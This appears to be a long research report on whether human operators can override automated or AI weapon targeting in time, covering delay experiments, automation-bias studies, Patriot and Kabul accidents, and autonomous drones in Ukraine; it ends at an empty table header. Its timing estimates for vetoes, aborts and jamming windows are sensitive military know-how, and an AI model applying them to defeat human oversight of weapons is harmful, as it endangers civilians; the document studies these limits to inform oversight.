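Pennington's simulator immediately displayed a small arrow whenever the operator moved a control. Participants found it most useful with the longer delays, because it assured them that a result would eventually appear. Pennington left the arrow on throughout, so he could not measure its effect. When a wire behind one of the switches broke, the arrow stopped appearing for that switch, which helped the team find the cause quickly.

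The arrow confirmed only that the operator's computer had registered the input. On a real link, it would look the same even if the command were lost on the way. This would be dangerous for a stop command, because the operator would mistake the arrow for the weapon's confirmation, which can arrive only after a signal has travelled to the weapon and back.

Other aids change how long the delay feels. *Sensory Manipulation as a Countermeasure to Robot Teleoperation Delays* (2023) reports a test in which 41 students placed objects with a remotely controlled robot. When they received immediate touch feedback, their accuracy no longer differed significantly from the level without delay. According to *Brain Functional Connectivity under Teleoperation Latency* (2023), such feedback can make the visual delay feel up to a second shorter. This is useful for placing an object but risky for a veto, because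 the deadline depends on the real delay and operators who underestimate it may press stop too late.

Operators' opinions of a system are not a reliable measure of how well they perform with it. Most of the Stanford students thought the predictor helped little or not at all, although it improved their steering in every condition. In the artery study by Chen and colleagues, 87.5% of attempts succeeded when the network lost 5% of its data packets, yet all eight clinicians rated that condition unacceptable. Their rating was reasonable, since one failure in eight attempts would be alarming in a real patient.

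### Approving and stopping

Supervision should tolerate longer delays than steering, because the software makes the rapid corrections and the person only has to decide. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) makes this argument for remotely operated vehicles, but adds that choosing a path for the vehicle may take more mental effort than driving it in the usual way.

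Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli (2021), in *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction*, studied a task closer to supervision. Twenty students directed simulated robots that pushed objects to a goal. A student clicked on an object and a destination, and the robots determined how to move the object there. The researchers varied the interval between screen updates from 0 to 2.5 seconds. With half a second between updates, students did not take significantly longer than with a continuous picture, but with one second they did. Based on completion time, workload and discomfort, the researchers rated usability as high up to half a second and low from 2 to 2.5 seconds.

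A gap between updates differs from a steady delay because the picture's age keeps changing. With an update every two seconds, the picture is fresh when it arrives and two seconds old just before the next one, so its average age is one second. The students also had no deadline, and a late click only lost them time. The study therefore shows that old pictures make even supervision slower and more tiring, but not how often a supervisor would be too late.

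In a follow-up with ten pairs of students, one partner sometimes received an update every quarter of a second and the other every 2.25 seconds. The partners then differed in awareness, workload and trust in the system. The same could happen in a targeting crew if the commander and the operator watch different video feeds.

Direct control can also tolerate a second of delay if the object stays where the operator leaves it, unlike an opponent in a dogfight. In their artery study, Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which operators guided a wire through the arteries of the heart. Adding up to one second of delay made no significant difference to the time they needed, though they began to notice the delay at about 400 milliseconds.

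For an operator who only approves or stops an engagement, the tolerable delay depends mainly on the length of the veto window. If the machine takes one second to respond, a two-second round trip leaves the operator 57 seconds of a 60-second window and no time in a three-second window. An operator who steers faces the delay again with every correction, so even half a second can matter throughout a long engagement.

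### Students, simulators and small samples

Most of these experiments test each participant at every delay. Because this compares people with themselves, ten participants can be enough to show that a longer delay makes steering worse, but they are too few to measure how often a rare failure occurs. If ten operators each attempted one veto and all succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that at least 99% of vetoes succeed, testers would need about 300 independent trials without a failure.

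Students are a reasonable stand-in for trained operators when testing whether delay makes steering harder, because training doesn't shorten the delay, but they are less useful for estimating how much harder it gets. In the Stanford pilot tests, people said they were still improving after three hours of driving with a delay, so experiments with brief practice may overstate the effect of delay. Individual skill also matters, as one of Thirtyacre's pilots averaged 0.668 at the longest delay, which is a strong attacking position.

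A simulator lets researchers change the delay and keep everything else the same, which would be impossible in combat, but it leaves out much of what a targeting decision involves. Thirtyacre excluded sensors and weapons to isolate flying skill. None of the participants had to tell a rocket launcher from a farm truck, and none believed that a mistake would kill anyone. Fear might make real operators faster, slower or more careless, but these experiments cannot show which.

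The experiments also kept their participants busy, whereas someone who supervises a reliable targeting system may watch it work correctly for hours before anything needs stopping, and must then doubt it despite that record.

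## Experiments on whether people override automation when they should

An operator who supervises targeting software can err by accepting a wrong proposal or by cancelling a right one. Researchers usually link wrong acceptances to automation bias, and wrong cancellations to *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it. An experiment has to measure both mistakes, because an operator who vetoed every attack would never accept a wrong proposal but would cancel every right one.

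A wrong proposal goes ahead in consent mode only if the operator approves it, but in veto mode it goes ahead unless the operator objects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. If operators judge themselves the same way, they may find it easier to let a doubtful attack go ahead in veto mode than to approve it in consent mode.

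### Supervising several drones at once

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared consent mode, veto mode and manual control in a simulation where one operator used remote vehicles to find targets. Performance was clearly best in consent mode.

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes a later experiment in which each operator managed four highly autonomous simulated drones that had to destroy a set of targets within a time limit. The software offered four levels of help, the highest of which was veto mode. Operators did best on several measures in veto mode, but their drones also destroyed friendly targets by mistake more often.

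Both results in veto mode could arise because the drone doesn't wait for approval, which makes it less likely to arrive late but also means nobody has to look at the target before it fires.

Operators performed worst when the software displayed a chart that predicted busy periods and suggested ways to ease them. They tried to perfect the schedule for all four drones instead of dealing with the next few minutes, and were soon overwhelmed. Mitchell and colleagues also found that drones waited for their operator mostly because the operator had not noticed that they needed attention, a problem that a faster stop button would not solve.

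*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) reviews later US Air Force experiments. In one, operators planned routes for either one or three simulated drones. They took longer when the software did most of the planning, because they spent time checking its imperfect suggestions. Supervisors should check suggestions this way, but a short veto window may not leave them enough time.

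In another experiment, operators divided new tasks among the drones and then changed the routes to match. They finished both jobs faster when both had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. A busier follow-up gave further evidence of *mode errors*, in which operators act on a false belief about what the automation is set to do. A targeting system that needs consent for vehicles but only allows a veto for incoming drones could cause the same confusion, and an operator who thinks the system is waiting for approval would see no reason to hurry.

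Switching between drones also takes time. The same review describes a display that showed an animated flight up to an overview and down to the new scene, instead of cutting straight from one drone's camera to another's. The results supported the idea that such a transition helps operators decide where to point the new camera, but the fully automatic version took about 7.5 seconds. In the earlier ten-second example, the operator had only seven usable seconds to veto, so the animation alone would have used them all.

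### Reversing a decision about whether to kill

People readily give up their own judgement about a target when a machine's advice contradicts it, even if that advice is random. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested this with a simulated drone mission in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, after reminding participants that mistakes could kill children.

In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked as enemies and four as civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants said which mark it had carried and how confident they were. A robot introduced as a fallible partner then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile, and they never learned whether they had been right.

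The first experiment in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* took place in a laboratory, and the second took place online with a larger and more varied group.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw reversed when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
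| Final answers that were right when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The fall in accuracy applies only to trials where the robot disagreed. When the robot agreed, participants almost always kept their answer, so the fall over all trials was about half as large.

If first answers in the laboratory experiment were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree, participants gave up an estimated 53% of their right answers and corrected about 72% of their wrong ones. They therefore had some sense of when they were wrong, but not enough to protect them from bad advice. The same calculation for the online experiment gives 70% of right answers given up and 62% of wrong ones corrected. This reverses the laboratory pattern and conflicts with the paper's own statistical model, so the split between right and wrong answers is uncertain.

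People who changed their identification had been less confident in it initially. In the laboratory, their initial confidence averaged 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer despite the robot's disagreement. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent also deferred to it more. The robot's appearance mattered much less. Online, people reversed 67.9% of their identifications with a humanoid robot that talked and gestured, and 65.1% with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box.

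Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people strongly tend to overtrust unreliable AI, but their participants had little chance to discover that it was unreliable. Someone who was right 72% of the time would have disagreed with a perfect adviser in about three of 12 trials. The random robot disagreed in six, and that difference is hard to notice without feedback. Online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and if that had been true, deferring to it would have been sensible.

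The researchers stress that the task did not model real military targeting. Participants also gave their own answer before hearing the robot's, whereas targeting software usually makes its proposal first. An operator who sees a box labelled "launcher" before forming an opinion might defer even more than the participants did.

### Cadets, civilians and experience with AI

Two related experiments used a task closer to military identification. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an answer that was randomly right or wrong, and respondents could change their own.

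Respondents with the least AI background changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among those with moderate background and 16% among those with the most. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The curve shows how often people changed their answers, which isn't the same as automation bias, because someone who changes a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. The upper end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 respondents answered both questions of a short AI quiz correctly. A more useful result is that, among respondents who did badly in the practice rounds, about half of the changes the paper counted led to a right answer for those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with more.

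Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where respondents could check the AI's answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and civilians did so in 9.0%. In trials in which the AI was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

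Even the adjusted rates probably understate how often people gave up a right answer, because they appear to include trials in which the respondent had already made the same mistake as the AI. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and civilians 52%. If they were as accurate in the timed rounds, about 11% of cadets and 35% of civilians who started with the right answer gave it up when the AI was wrong.

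The paper suggests that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' better performance, but says it cannot prove this. The adjusted comparison controls for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex, but it cannot fully separate the effect of training from differences in who enters West Point, or from changes during the three years between the surveys, when chatbots made AI errors much more familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets volunteered, and none was working as a targeting operator.

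Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone "extensive testing and training" as when it was still being tested (8.5% against 4.6%). It made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the experiment made all advisers right or wrong at random, so the one described as better tested was no more accurate, and the cadets were reacting sensibly to a misleading description. A reassuring label on a targeting screen could similarly lead operators to accept more proposals even if the proposals were no better.

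### Why the rates differ so much

Holbrook's participants changed their identification in most cases of disagreement, while few cadets gave up a right answer. The groups and tasks differed in many ways, but the most relevant difference is probably whether people could check their identifications. Cadets had a guide that let them compare the aircraft's features in the easier rounds. Holbrook's participants had to rely on their memory of a mark they had seen for less than a second.

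Operators can show two kinds of automation bias. Some could check a proposal but don't bother, and better habits or a less crowded screen might help them. Others look for contrary evidence but find nothing clear enough to rely on, and telling them to trust themselves more would not make the evidence clearer.

### Cancelling right proposals

The evidence on whether people cancel correct proposals is weaker. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. But the AI was right in only about half the trials, so these figures would mean that people rejected nearly 90% of its correct advice.

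More likely, the count includes people who already had the right answer and so had no reason to change it. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of all rounds, which would give about 519 trials. The paper reports 516, so its count seems to include nearly every trial with AI advice, whether or not the AI agreed with the cadet. We cannot tell from these figures how often operators would cancel a correct proposal.

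In Holbrook's drone experiment, participants were less likely to reverse their judgement when they had first identified a target as a civilian ally than as an enemy. In targeting, this reluctance would lead to fewer wrong attacks, but operators would also cancel more correct ones. Many people would consider that the right balance. The experiment is only limited evidence, though, because nobody's life was at risk in the simulation, either from firing or from holding fire.

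People may treat advice on facts differently from advice on morals. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, several participants who received advice from a robot said they did not trust a computer's morals. One called the robot useful for intelligence but not for advice, and none reported following its advice blindly. These are self-reports, and people may not notice how much advice has influenced them. Operators who distrust a machine's ethics might still accept its identification of a target, because a target label looks like a fact even though an attack may depend on it.

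### Objects that the software does not mark

Operators can also miss something because the software never draws attention to it. Researchers call this an *error of omission*, as opposed to an *error of commission*, which is acting on wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues could not measure omissions, because respondents could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Holbrook's robot also gave a verdict in every trial. Neither experiment shows how many unmarked targets people would miss while looking at marked ones.

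Suppose, for example, that the software marks 95 of 100 rocket launchers, and an operator who searched the picture carefully would find 80% of the other five. Together they would find 99. If the boxes draw the operator's attention so strongly that he or she finds only 20% of the unmarked launchers, they would find 96. That is still more than the software would find alone, so a test that counted only the total might not reveal the problem.

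The effect on civilians could be much more serious, because software that looks for launchers doesn't draw boxes around bystanders. An operator can correctly agree that a box contains a launcher and still fail to notice the bus beside it. This would count as a success in an experiment on identification. To measure the failure, researchers would have to place unmarked civilians near correctly marked targets and count how many operators stop the attack.

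### Feeling which target the automation follows

A supervisor may also fail to notice that the automation has switched targets. Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024), in *Embodied Supervision*, tested whether feeling the controls move helps. A human operator, standing in for automation, used a joystick to follow one of three moving targets with a cursor, occasionally switching targets. Ten participants aged 20 to 26 watched all three targets and the cursor, and pressed a key to show which target the operator was following.

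Participants did this under three conditions. In the haptic condition, they rested a hand on a second joystick that was physically linked to the operator's and moved with it. In the visual condition, they could see the second joystick moving but did not touch it. In the third condition, this joystick stood still.

| Condition | Time with the correct target selected | Average delay in selecting it |
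|---|---|---|
| Joystick felt | 88.3% | 0.49 s |
| Joystick seen | 84.7% | 0.56 s |
| No joystick movement | 86.6% | 0.61 s |

In theory, the extra signal from the joystick should help because the joystick controlled the cursor's speed rather than its position, so a push to the right shows where the cursor is about to go before it has moved far. In simulation, combining this signal with the cursor's position reduced the typical error in estimating the target's position by about 30%.

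The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Participants were significantly more accurate when they felt the joystick move than when they saw it move. No other two conditions differed significantly in accuracy, so the experiment, which had ten participants, did not show that feeling the joystick move was better than having no joystick movement. Some participants found the visible joystick distracting. The operator also followed the target less accurately in the two conditions with linked joysticks, partly because of the extra weight. The participants' performance depended heavily on the operator's.

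Gilbert and colleagues did not test an override or delay the signals. Over a real link, the joystick movement would also reach the operator late. The haptic condition saved about a tenth of a second compared with no joystick movement, a small gain on a link with a two-second round trip. A haptic signal might be more useful for telling operators who are looking elsewhere that the automation has changed target, but that would need a separate test.

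### Time pressure, workload, accuracy and explanations

Time pressure probably makes people rely more on the machine. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, respondents changed their answer after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Difficulty depended on both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the result does not isolate the effect of time. People who rely more on the machine reject fewer of its correct proposals but accept more of its wrong ones.

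Automation can reduce operators' workload and so give them more time to look. Ruff and Calhoun report that in one of the Air Force experiments, operators dealt with images sooner when software handled more of the routing. But operators also have to check the software, which takes more work as the number of proposals grows. An overloaded operator in veto mode can save effort by checking less, and nothing on the screen will look wrong until a bad proposal gets through. In consent mode, unchecked proposals pile up visibly, so a commander can at least see that the operator can't keep up.

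More accurate software can make its supervisor worse at catching errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Fewer errors can still get through overall with the more accurate software. If software is wrong in 10% of its proposals and the operator catches 80% of the errors, 2% of all proposals are errors that get through. If the software is wrong in 1% of its proposals and the operator, having become careless, catches only 20% of the errors, the figure is 0.8%.

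The danger comes when the accurate software suddenly gets worse, for instance because an enemy starts using decoys. If its error rate rises to 10% and the operator still catches only 20% of the errors, 8% of all proposals are errors the operator misses. That is four times as many as with the worse software and the careful operator. These numbers are invented, but they show why a good record in ordinary conditions is weak evidence of how well an operator will catch errors in unusual ones.

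According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective explanation designs encourage people to question the software's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A message such as "94% confident" gives an operator nothing to check. "Launcher: tubes on rear deck" tells them where to look, but it might also persuade them that a farm truck's pipes are launch tubes. Neither message helps if reading it takes most of the time available for a veto.

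### Delay and automation error together

No published experiment appears to have varied both the software's errors and the communication delay. Experiments on delay mostly gave people a task without misleading advice, while the advice experiments by Holbrook, Kahn and their colleagues had no delayed link. The earlier estimate that an operator with a two-second round trip would stop about 70% of wrong attacks combines the two sets of results. It is valid only if delay doesn't affect how well or how quickly the operator recognises an error.

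Delay could easily affect both error recognition and reaction time. Every closer look with the camera requires another signal round trip, so operators may check less. An old or jerky picture may also make them less sure of what they see, and Holbrook's less confident participants deferred more. If delay lowered the share of errors the operator recognises from 80% to 60% and raised the median reaction time from four seconds to five, an operator with seven usable seconds would stop about 45% of wrong attacks instead of 70%.

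If delay keeps the target box lagging behind the truck, an operator might also start to distrust the software's identifications as well as its positions. Suppose such an operator tries to reject 90% of wrong proposals instead of 80%, but also 25% of right ones instead of 5%. With the original reaction times, the operator would stop about 78% of wrong attacks but also about 22% of right ones, up from 4%. Existing experiments can't show which reaction to delay is more common, and the same operator might have both at different times.

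Testing this would take many trials. Researchers would need about 60 independent wrong proposals in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 45% at the usual 5% significance level. If the software were wrong once in a hundred proposals, each condition would need about 6,000 proposals. Researchers can save time by making errors more common, as Holbrook and colleagues did with their random robot, but participants then don't see the long run of correct proposals that leads a real operator to stop checking.

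## Evidence from accidents and from weapons in use

Accident investigations cover trained crews and real missiles, which the experiments lacked. They can't separate causes as an experiment can, because nobody can repeat a shootdown with a better display. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were close to their weapons and had no long-distance delay, while the people behind the Kabul drone strike of 2021 watched from far away. Both groups could have stopped the attack, and a faster link would probably not have changed what they did.

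### The Tornado over Kuwait

At 23:48 GMT on 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and the navigator. The best public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry.

The aircraft had an IFF ("identification friend or foe") device, which answers coded radio queries from friendly forces. It worked when ground crew checked it before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.

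As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The battery's screen showed a missile coming straight at the crew. They had about one minute to decide, and they sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired.

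The crew also had little outside information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The battery could send the encrypted IFF query, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler query that all coalition aircraft used.

The crew had a minute, enough time to press a button, but nothing on their screen or radio gave them a reason to hold fire. The operator in the earlier timing example, with a median reaction time of four seconds, would almost never miss a one-minute deadline, and a two-second round trip would use only 3% of it.

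Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence summary states that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, because the crew appeared to be its target. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules of engagement.

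The British summary describes a crew that decided to engage and launched the missile, which sounds like consent mode. If so, requiring a person's approval did not protect the Tornado, because the machine's mistake led the person to approve.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Bertuccelli's *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (2004) lists two more incidents. On 25 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the radar and destroyed it without hurting anyone. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

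In the Navy case, two Patriot batteries each reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, where staff believed they had to respond quickly. The batteries' reports may not have been independent, because both used the same kind of radar and software. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers also broke launch procedures, but that the published summary did not identify those procedures or explain why the batteries had misidentified the jet. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the command took more than 20 months to release the findings.

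The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, examined Patriot's performance in the whole campaign. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and at least eight of those engagements succeeded. Its other two engagements, 18% of the total of 11, were against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days, so Patriot fired on only about one flight in 20,000. That error rate would look excellent in a test, but as in the earlier example of rare targets, it led to a large share of wrong engagements because there were far more friendly flights than missiles.

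The Defense Science Board found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in training exercises, and that air defence systems shared too little information. Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", which suits a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator control, which it said would require new software, displays and training.

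Patriot also has a radio link to its interceptors after launch. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how the battery can use this link to send updated sensor readings that change an interceptor's course. If the battery has mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile, better readings only guide the interceptor to the aircraft more accurately until someone recognises the error.

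Even then, an order to stop can be slow to come. The Navy's investigation of the USS *Gettysburg* shootdown described earlier, quoted in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, found that the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. A satellite delay of one or two seconds hardly matters compared with five minutes of confusion.

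### Kabul, 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. Three days later, an American Reaper drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a residential courtyard in the city. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

US forces had watched the car for about eight hours. They had intelligence about a planned attack involving a white Corolla, and thought the containers that Ahmadi and his colleagues loaded were explosives. The containers were probably for water. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, acknowledged on 17 September that the strike was a mistake.

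Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported in November that he found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the strike to errors in execution combined with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He also told reporters that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch but was easy to miss unless the viewer was looking for one.

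| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 8 hours before launch | US forces begin following the car |
| About 2 minutes before launch | A child is visible in the drone's video |
| Launch | The Reaper fires one Hellfire |
| Seconds before impact | The CIA warns that civilians are probably present, according to unnamed sources quoted by CNN |
| 19 days later | Central Command acknowledges the mistake |

A Reaper's Hellfire normally follows a laser spot, so a crew can try to divert it in flight by moving the spot to open ground. Suppose the round-trip delay is two seconds, the crew needs four seconds to react and the missile needs three to steer clear. The crew could then protect only people who appeared at least nine seconds before impact. The CIA's warning came too late to divert the missile if only two or three seconds were left. If there was more time, whether the missile could still have turned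 away depends on how many seconds were left and how fast the warning reached the crew.

Two minutes before launch, the crew had an override and enough time to use it, even over a very slow link, so delay doesn't explain why they failed to react to the child. They believed they were looking at a bomber's car.

No targeting software is known to have chosen the car, so the Kabul strike is evidence about remote operators rather than AI. Experiments on automation bias suggest that operators could have found it harder to give up their belief about the car if software had marked it with a box labelled "suspect vehicle".

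### Overrides that leave no record

Accident reports can show how an override fails but not how often, because investigators usually study attacks that hit the wrong people. If an operator cancels a wrong attack in time, nobody dies and there is seldom an inquiry. If operators stopped 90 out of 100 wrong attacks, the inquiries into the other ten would all describe a failed override. If they stopped only ten, the inquiries into the other 90 would also all describe failures.

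The American operation against a Chinese ship, described earlier, is a rare example of a recorded success, and it became public only through unnamed sources. Investigators also know more about some failures than others. The Tornado inquiry had an accident data recorder, wreckage, and witnesses from two allied countries, which is more evidence than most inquiries into the deaths of foreign civilians have.

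### Aborting a dive and landing by satellite

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that waits over an area and then dives on a target. ARI lists the Harpy class among weapons that can select and engage targets without a human under defined conditions. The original Israeli Harpy homes in on radar signals by itself. The later Harop and the American Switchblade carry a camera and a data link, and their makers advertise that an operator can break off an attack and return the munition to waiting over the area.

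This abort function is one of the few overrides in service that work after the attack has begun, but it needs a link to the munition. *(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest*, a Polish article on autonomous drones from OKO.press, describes the final phase of a drone strike as the one vulnerable to jamming. An operator is also most likely to see a reason to abort during that phase.

In an invented example, a munition dives 1,000 metres at 70 metres per second and needs the last 200 metres to pull out. A civilian appears as the dive begins, and the operator has the same reaction times as in the earlier timing examples.

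| Link during the dive | Usable time | Aborts that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s round trip, holds throughout | 11.2 s | 98% |
| 2 s round trip, holds throughout | 9.4 s | 96% |
| 0.2 s round trip, lost 500 m before impact | 6.9 s | 86% |

Losing the link early hinders an abort more here than satellite delay does. If a civilian appears after the link is lost, no abort can succeed.

Remote pilots have a similar problem when they land. The US Air Force has long used two crews for a Reaper flight. A crew at the airfield handles takeoff and landing over a direct radio link, and a distant crew flies the rest of the mission by satellite. In the tracking experiment by Leslie and colleagues, people with a delay of 1.2 seconds could not follow movements faster than about one full swing every eight seconds, which is far too slow to correct an aircraft close to the ground.

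More recently, the Air Force has also begun to land Reapers over the satellite link, with software on the aircraft making the fine corrections. It has therefore dealt with delay in two ways, by moving the operator closer and by automating the corrections that must be made quickly. This is good evidence that delay matters for steering, but much weaker evidence that it matters for a veto, where the operator only has to send one command in time.

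### Jamming and the last phase of an attack in Ukraine

Jamming has pushed armies in Ukraine towards onboard control as well. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that until now machine vision has been used on a large scale only for the final stage of an attack. An operator chooses the target, and the drone locks on and follows it automatically, so it can hit the target even if jamming breaks the link.

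The operator loses the override when the link breaks. If a drone flying towards a truck at 25 metres per second loses contact 500 metres away, nobody can stop it during the last 20 seconds of flight.

Jamming affects navigation too. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia's V2U attack drone navigates by comparing its camera picture with stored photographs of the terrain because jamming has made satellite navigation unreliable. Such a drone may need no outside signal to reach its target area.

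Some newer weapons use software for more than the final approach. A weapons expert quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) said that Ukraine can send hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough target area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them to Russian military targets as they find them. This description doesn't make clear whether an operator approves each target. Ukrainian officials insist that their rules forbid using AI to make the final decision to attack.

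Automation is most advanced in air defence. Zavadska (2026), in *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds*, reports that a Ukrainian system tested in combat automates 95% of the work of intercepting Shahed attack drones. The percentage doesn't show how much control the operator has. If the remaining 5% includes the decision to attack, the system is in consent mode. If it covers only loading and launching, nobody approves the target. According to The Cipher Brief, another Ukrainian interceptor, Octopus, does not need a person to approve each interception.

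### The "Terminator" test

In June 2026, news outlets around the world reported that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers without human control. The original *New Scientist* article appeared on 10 June and described a test from about two years earlier. All the accounts depend on one named source, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of a Ukrainian drone company, who spoke at a press event at the Ukrainian embassy in London.

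HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* gives a detailed version of Kokhanovskyy's account. A Ukrainian unit near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar launched ten quadcopters, which flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes. They then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for and attacked targets. He said there was no connection to the drones and no video, and that everything in the area would die. The unit later sent piloted drones, which found a couple of dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

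Nobody recorded the attacks. According to the Slovenian article *Potrjeno* (2026), Ukrainians inferred that the autonomous drones had killed the soldiers partly because the scene resembled the results of ordinary drone attacks. But ordinary drones could also have left such a scene. Kokhanovskyy was not at the test, and OKO.press reports that Ukraine's defence and foreign ministries did not answer questions about it.

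Retellings disagree about the communications link. Homeland Security Newswire describes the drones as cut off from the link. Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, writes that they lost contact with their operator after entering the area, which makes the attack sound like a response to jamming. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the swarm cut its own link. Kokhanovskyy's quoted words fit a deliberate absence of contact much better than an accidental loss. The test is therefore poor evidence of what a supervised drone does when jamming interrupts its link to the operator.

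### The drone without an antenna

The evidence is stronger for a Russian attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station. Meduza reports that Ukrainian investigators found no antenna for communicating with an operator on the Molniya drones they examined. The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.

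An explosion could destroy an antenna, but other drones of the same kind had failed to detonate and were largely intact. *New York Times* reporters saw the wreckage of two drones and photographed the small Nvidia computers inside. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that these were its Jetson Orin modules, according to *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* (Tom's Hardware). The wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the *New York Times* article.

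A missing antenna shows only that nobody could steer the drone, which might have been flying to fixed coordinates and using its camera to navigate. The main evidence that it selected a target is the unencrypted software, which according to Ukrainian officials listed the kinds of objects the drone was trained to recognise and attack. Those officials belong to one side in the war, and no independent expert is known to have confirmed their reading of the code.

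The drone's autonomy was also limited. Human operators chose the petrol station, and software then picked an object there, probably a propane tank. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. But Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* reports her view that such technology does not make a weapon autonomous at every stage of an operation.

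The drone also missed the object it had selected. Tom's Hardware reports that it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The immediate cause of the deaths was therefore a navigation failure, not a misidentification. A pilot with a good link might have steered round the building or called off the attack, but the Russian operators had aimed at a petrol station in a city and might not have wanted to.

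| Claim | Main evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
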